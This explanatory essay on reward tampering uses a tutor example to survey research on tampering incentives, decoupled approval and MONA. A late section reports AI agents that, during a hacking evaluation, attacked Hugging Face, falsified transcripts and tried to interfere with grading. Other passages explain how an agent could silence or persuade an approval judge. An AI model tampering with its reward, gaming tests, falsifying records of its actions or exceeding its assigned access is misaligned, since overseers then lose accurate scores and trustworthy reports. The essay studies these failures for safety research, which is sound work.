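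Finally, the tester needs to know what the agent believes. The mistaken tutor tidies homework because it thinks neatness causes understanding. Tidying actually leaves understanding unchanged, so a tester who has the correct model and follows the definition will hold understanding at its present level. The tutor stops tidying once it learns that understanding can't change. Under the behavioural definition, it was therefore tidying in order to keep understanding at that level. The proof that the two definitions agree doesn't cover this tutor, because it isn't robustly optimal. To get the right answer, the tester would have to guarantee the two-unit improvement the tutor expected, and would need to know about the tutor's false belief to choose that number.

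## Reward tampering as a case of causal Goodhart

A judge has to know something about teaching to see what is wrong with tidying homework. If the tutor instead plans to open the school's marking software and add three points to every score, a judge can see without that knowledge that the plan raises scores without helping the students.

The plan is an example of reward tampering, in which an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analysed reward tampering with causal diagrams and looked for ways to design agents with no reason to do it.

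### What counts as tampering

A reward process usually includes a reward function, which is a program that turns information about the world into a number. It also includes whatever supplies that information, and often some way for people to correct or retrain the function. An agent can tamper with any of these:

- **The reward function.** A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.
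- **The feedback that trains the function.** An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update, with a reward function that always pays the maximum.
- **The function's inputs.** A self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

Gaming a reward function differs from tampering because the agent leaves the reward process alone and exploits a mistake in what that process rewards. The tutor could game the test by teaching only the topics that come up every year. The students' answers would accurately reflect what they know about those topics, and the marking would work as designed. The boundary is somewhat blurred, since Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from their definition of tampering but also call input tampering a variety of gaming, because the agent feeds false inputs to a function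 that still works as written.

Using the answer key is a case of input tampering. The designer assumed that students' answers would come from what they understood, and the key breaks that connection before the marking starts.

Whether something counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. They expect the reward function to match their wishes under certain conditions, for example that nobody edits its code. An agent tampers with the function if its influence makes one of those conditions fail. Designers also accept some variation in the inputs, so a robot may turn its head, which changes what its camera shows, but it may not tape a picture over the lens. To identify tampering, someone therefore has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and which conditions should hold, because a record of states, actions and rewards is not enough.

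### Two routes to the reward

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1. An agent that simply maximizes its reward will set both to +1 and then push everything into the goal area.

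In the causal diagram, the designers want the agent to use the path that runs from its action to the state of the world and then to the reward. A second path runs from the action to the settings of the reward function and then to the reward, bypassing the diamonds. With input tampering, the extra path runs from the action to the link between the world and the sensor, then to the sensor's reading, and then to the reward.

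The tutor's equations can also represent reward tampering. Let T be a setting in the marking software that adds the same number of points to every score, so that M = G + K + T. The designer expects T to stay at 0. If the tutor sets it to 3, the score (M) rises by 3 and understanding (G) doesn't change. This is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, except that the agent does it instead of the regulator. Because T was constant in the data the designer studied, the tampering is also a normal cobra effect. Input tampering interferes one step earlier, as when a teacher dictates exam answers, so it is the intermediary case in the same taxonomy.

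The path alone doesn't guarantee that tampering will increase the agent's reward. If the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, for instance, the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

### What the judge has to know

The argument that a judge needs causal knowledge of the task relied on two worlds with identical past data, in which the same plan deserved different verdicts. But changing the marking software deserves the same verdict in both worlds. The table shows each plan's gain in understanding minus its cost, assuming that changing the software costs the tutor 0.1, the same as the answer key.

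| World | Practice raised by 3 | Neatness raised by 3 | Software adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice → understanding → neatness | 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Neatness → understanding → practice | −2 | 1.5 | −0.1 |

A judge can reject the software plan without knowing which world the tutor is in. The judge does need to know how the reward process works, but the designers built that process, so they know where the marking program runs, who may change it and where its inputs come from. They can therefore tell the judge to set J to −1 for any plan with an intended step that changes the reward by some means other than doing the task. The word "intended" excludes accidents, such as a robot bumping into its own camera.

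This makes tampering a much better case for an intent term than neat homework. The judge's advantage is largest when the agent tampers with the reward function itself, because anyone can run the program on test inputs and check the outputs. Everitt and colleagues point out that the link between the world and the function's inputs is harder to examine. If an agent tapes a picture of a diamond in front of a camera, the camera still accurately records what is there. To call this tampering, the judge has to know that the task concerns real diamonds and that the picture isn't one, which takes some knowledge of the task but far less than knowing how to find diamonds.

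### Repairing tests and influencing users

The rule is harder to apply when changing the reward process is part of the job. Suppose a programming agent earns a point for each of ten tests its program passes, and the user asks it to repair a test that is wrong. Editing the test means editing the reward function, so a judge with a simple list of parts the agent must not change would condemn the work the user asked for. Everitt and colleagues' definition works better here because the request changes the intended conditions. The agent may repair the faulty test but may not rewrite the others to suit its program.

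To enforce this, the judge has to know which test is faulty. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, one test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. An agent that changes the expected answer to 0 has repaired the test. An agent with a faulty program might instead change a correct test to match the program's wrong output. Both agents edit an expected answer, and both can gain a point, so only a judge that knows the right answers can tell the repair from the tampering. A designer could avoid this by scoring the program on separate tests that the agent cannot edit, but someone would have to write those tests and get them right.

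When users' ratings are the reward, the most important part of the reward process is the user rather than anything the designers built. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant trained to maximize its user's satisfaction. It might learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for example by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. They count this as tampering that already happens if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms are meant to provide useful content.

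Good service changes users' minds too. A tutor that gets a bored student interested in mathematics has changed what the student wants, and the student will probably rate the lessons more highly. In a causal diagram, this looks the same as flattering the student into giving better ratings, since both paths run from the tutor's action through the student's attitudes to the reward. The judge has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and the designers' knowledge of their own software doesn't help with that. A plan to make a single recommendation may also look harmless, even if thousands of similar recommendations gradually change a user's tastes.

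### When the plan reaches the judge

Adding an intent term makes the judge part of the reward process, because the agent's total score is S = M + λJ. Suppose the tutor can make the judge always report J = 0, perhaps by altering the record that the judge reads, and that doing so lowers the tutor's score by c. It can then hand out the answer key and score 2.9 − c, compared with 1 for practice. If c is less than 1.9, no value of λ will deter it, because J stays at 0.

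A larger λ can give the agent more reason to tamper with the judge. A tutor that hands out the key openly loses λ points, which it can avoid by silencing the judge. At λ = 2, it would give up as much as 1.9 points to do this before practice became the better plan, whereas it would have had no reason to silence the judge when λ was 0. Everitt and colleagues describe a related limit on using the reward function itself to penalize tampering, which is that the penalty no longer applies once the agent has replaced the function.

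The judge can avoid part of the problem by rating each action from the agent's description, before the agent carries it out. A tampering action then comes too late to change its own rating. Uesato and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop approval, and they consider it impractical because a supervisor has to respond at every step.

Rating plans in advance also doesn't protect against a plan worded to persuade the judge that a bad action is good. MONA leaves agents with the same incentive to write such plans. The designers can tell the judge to mark down manipulation, but this deters only the attempts that the judge notices. The judge can't reject every plan that tries to be convincing, because an honest explanation also changes the judge's opinion.

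### Judging the future by today's reward function

Designers can instead try to make tampering useless to the agent, so that nobody has to detect it. Everitt and colleagues look for objectives under which an agent has no reason to tamper even if it can. They doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable.

One of these is current-reward-function optimization, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Let θₜ stand for the settings of the reward function at time t. An ordinary agent planning at time k tries to maximize

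R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + …

where each future state S is scored by whatever function will be in place at the time. The redesigned agent maximizes

R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

so it judges every future state by the function it has now. A tutor built this way would evaluate the plan to add three points with the present marking software, in which T is 0. The plan would bring in nothing and cost 0.1.

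The agent's later decisions will still depend on its later reward function. An agent that plans for this has a reason to keep its current function, so that its future actions serve its present aims. In the grid world, this agent gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the two squares. It leaves the settings alone, but it also evades correction, which the designers would regard as another form of tampering.

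The other version plans as though it will keep pursuing its current reward function whatever happens. It gains nothing from protecting or changing the function, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that this agent has no instrumental goal of influencing its reward function, given two assumptions. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend on the state of the world, not on the function's settings. The first assumption fails if, for example, other people can read the function and will cooperate only with agents that have a particular one.

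This design doesn't deal with the answer key, because today's marking software gives full marks to copied answers. A tutor that judges the future by that software still values the key at 2.9. For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to reward an agent according to its own beliefs about the world. A robot that has taped pictures of diamonds to its lens still has reason to track where the real diamonds are, because it needs accurate beliefs to predict what it will see. A tutor rewarded for what it believes about its students' understanding would gain nothing by handing out the key. But the designers would have to interpret the agent's internal beliefs correctly, which is as difficult as finding its operative reasons. The agent must also sometimes observe real progress, or its beliefs won't contain the relevant information.

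### Learning a target the agent cannot move

Another approach, aimed at feedback tampering, is for the agent to treat people's corrections as evidence about a fixed target. The agent in the grid world would try to satisfy the user's actual preferences, which it doesn't know at first. In this model it can't change those preferences, so its only reason to influence the feedback is to learn more about them. It would visit the user early because the user's correction is informative.

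This agent needs a good model of how preferences lead to feedback. The designers have to supply part of that model, because the agent never observes the true preferences and so can't check the model against them. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Wanting information can also lead an agent to cause harm, and Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates its user.

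Alternatively, the agent can predict what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and then optimize that function. In the grid world, the harmless policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent can work out that the user would then have corrected the function to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It cannot improve its score by corrupting the real feedback, because the score depends on the feedback it would have received under the harmless policy. However, it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

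None of these methods corrects a reward function that was wrong from the start. An agent could leave the function unaltered and still exploit its flaws, as a tutor could leave a bad test unaltered and still raise scores by teaching to it.

### Rating each step on its own

"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback", which reports the school mathematics experiment, argues that rewarding individual steps also removes an incentive to tamper. Suppose an assistant gives a slightly less useful reply than usual, which lowers its rating by 0.2, but the reply makes the user easier to please, which raises each of the next ten ratings by 0.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the reply with all eleven effects, which total +0.8. If the reply is rewarded only for its own rating, the total is −0.2. The reply may still change the user's attitude, but training no longer favours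 it for doing so.

This argument requires that the later ratings not affect the reward for the earlier step, which is also how MONA works. It therefore shares MONA's limits, and an assistant may still influence users by accident or with a single manipulative reply that they like at the time.

The researchers contrasted this with finding and penalizing sequences of actions that lead to tampering. A penalty works only on tampering that people can detect, and it is hard to tell whether a system has influenced someone's preferences. They also warned that designers might fix the most obvious problems and leave the underlying cause in place. An intent term is open to the same criticism, because the judge has to recognize the tampering in the plan.

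The argument for rating steps separately still has one gap, because a step that takes effect before its own rating arrives can corrupt that rating. For example, a tutor might alter the rating software and then receive an inflated score for doing so.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues closed this gap by separating the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor rates. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training uses the rating only to adjust how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

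Suppose the tutor is equally likely to choose practice or to alter the rating software, and that altering the software adds 3 points to the next rating, whichever action is being rated. The supervisor's honest rating is 1 for practice and −0.1 for altering the software, which teaches nothing and carries a 0.1 penalty.

| Plan being rated | Honest rating | Average recorded rating when the tutor carries out the plan being rated | Average recorded rating with decoupling |
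|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Alter the rating software | −0.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

Without decoupling, altering the software appears 1.9 points better than practice. With decoupling, the tutor alters the software half the time regardless of which plan it asks about, so both averages rise by 1.5 points and practice keeps the 1.1-point lead it has without tampering.

The general proof concerns policy gradients, a common training method that makes highly rated actions more likely. Let δ(k) be the honest rating of the action asked about, c the corruption added by the action taken, and g(k) the change in the policy's settings that most increases the probability of k. In a given state, the average update is proportional to

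E[(δ(k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(k) g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)]

The last term splits into two averages because the agent chose the two actions independently. The average of g(k) is zero, since an agent can't make all its actions more likely at once. The corruption therefore drops out, leaving the same average update as honest ratings would give. Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. That version can end up tampering unless designers add a correction for how often the agent asks about each action.

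The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every rating. If tampering instead replaces all ratings with a constant, the agent has nothing to learn from. The problem is worse if tampering raises only its own rating. In the tutor example, altering the software would then average 1.4 and practice would average 1. Altering would beat practice whenever the tutor already chose it more than about 37% of the time. So decoupling can handle a user who starts rating everything more generously, but it may fail if the agent has persuaded the user to approve of its tampering.

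Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering. Agents trained with standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents avoided it and still did the task well. A program supplied accurate approval ratings, so the experiments did not test the method with fallible human supervisors.

That accuracy matters when comparing decoupled approval with a penalty. A judge who penalizes tampering has to recognize it but needs to know little about the task. With decoupled approval, the supervisor doesn't need to know that altering the software inflates ratings, but must know which actions are useful. A supervisor who relies on past data would rate neat homework above practice, and decoupling would not keep the tutor from learning the same mistake. Uesato and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, and a designer could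 reasonably penalize blatant tampering and also use training that doesn't reward the subtler kinds.

### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a form of sensor tampering in Camera Dropbox, the grid world that Heath later used. An agent has to push a box into a hole, earning 1 point for each box that goes in and losing 0.01 for each step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box entering, so the agent should earn the point only once. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then put two boxes into the hole.

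Cheating takes longer but still earns more. In the standard version, an episode lasts at most 50 steps, and an agent that uses them all loses 0.5 points. If it spends those steps blocking the camera and scoring twice, it earns 1.5, while an honest agent always earns less than 1. This is close to Everitt and colleagues' input tampering, although the camera affects when rewards stop rather than how large they are.

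The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. They gave it approval based on how valuable each situation would be to an agent that behaves as intended. An agent that optimized only its next step never learned to block the camera, while one that looked far enough ahead did. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon long enough for the agent to perform well but too short for it to learn to cheat.

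Heath's March 2026 study of learned approval also reran the simplest form of this experiment. Heath took the figures for neural networks trained with ordinary reinforcement learning or MONA from data that the original team had released, so these figures are not an independent replication. Only the results with learned approval come from new training runs.

| Outcome | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA with perfect approval | MONA with the best learned approval |
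|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Did neither | 0.7% | 0.1% | 88.1% |

The first two columns strongly support removing the incentive, at least in this small world and with an approver that knows the value of every move. The result for learned approval is harder to interpret because that agent's average return was −0.363, not much better than the −0.5 an agent would get by letting all 50 steps pass without scoring.

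Heath's program used 512 examples to train two classifiers, one to predict whether a move belonged to intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it belonged to cheating. Approval was the first prediction minus the second, so the learned approver relied on recognizing tampering, much as a judge with an intent term would. If the agent had learned the task without cheating, the result would not have shown how much was due to the short horizon and how much to the penalty for recognized cheating.

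### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The evaluation, ExploitGym, asks an agent to use a particular software weakness to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research examined the attack in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). They found that about 700 agents took part, and that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answers.

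Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation. Within hours, they found a way to generate the correct flags without breaking into anything. Submitting one would have been much like using the answer key. But the agents had read about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They called such a scorer "causal". OpenAI had not included this check, so the flag alone would have been enough.

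The agents therefore believed that a judge would score how they had reached the result, which is something like an intent term. Because of this belief, they avoided the easy cheat, but they also spent days looking for ways to make a flag seem legitimate. They tried to substitute easier versions of the target software, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere with the grading. They turned to Hugging Face hoping that data from other ExploitGym runs would reveal how the scorer worked.

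The agents' written reasoning was often explicit about this. One considered creating a log with a "sanitized fake trajectory" because the scorer might give it priority over the real record. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering transcripts always aimed to trick the automated scorer and never mentioned deceiving people. Stated reasons can mislead, but the agents' behaviour supports the same conclusion. An agent whose only goal was the flag could have stopped once it had one. These agents kept working, as we would expect from the guarantee test if their goal was a passing score.

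Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. METR found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

How well this fits the definition of reward tampering depends on the activity. Interfering with the grading would be tampering with the reward function, and falsifying transcripts would be tampering with its inputs. Studying the scorer is neither, because it does not change the reward function. But the agents studied it in order to tamper, so a judge who read their plans could have objected before anyone altered anything. Strictly speaking, the agents were also pursuing an evaluation score, which need not be a reward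 used in training. No scorer read the transcripts, so falsifying them could not have raised anyone's score. As with the bomber who buys a dud, this affects whether the plan could succeed but not what the agents intended.

METR's investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, and the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. The percentages are rough, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and might have missed more skilful falsification.

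The agents seemed much less interested in hiding their reasoning, even though a scorer that read their full transcripts could have seen it. METR is not sure why, but one possibility it raises is that the agents learned not to worry about a scorer reading their chain of thought because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, the reasoning revealed so much about their motives partly because the agents didn't expect anyone to score it.
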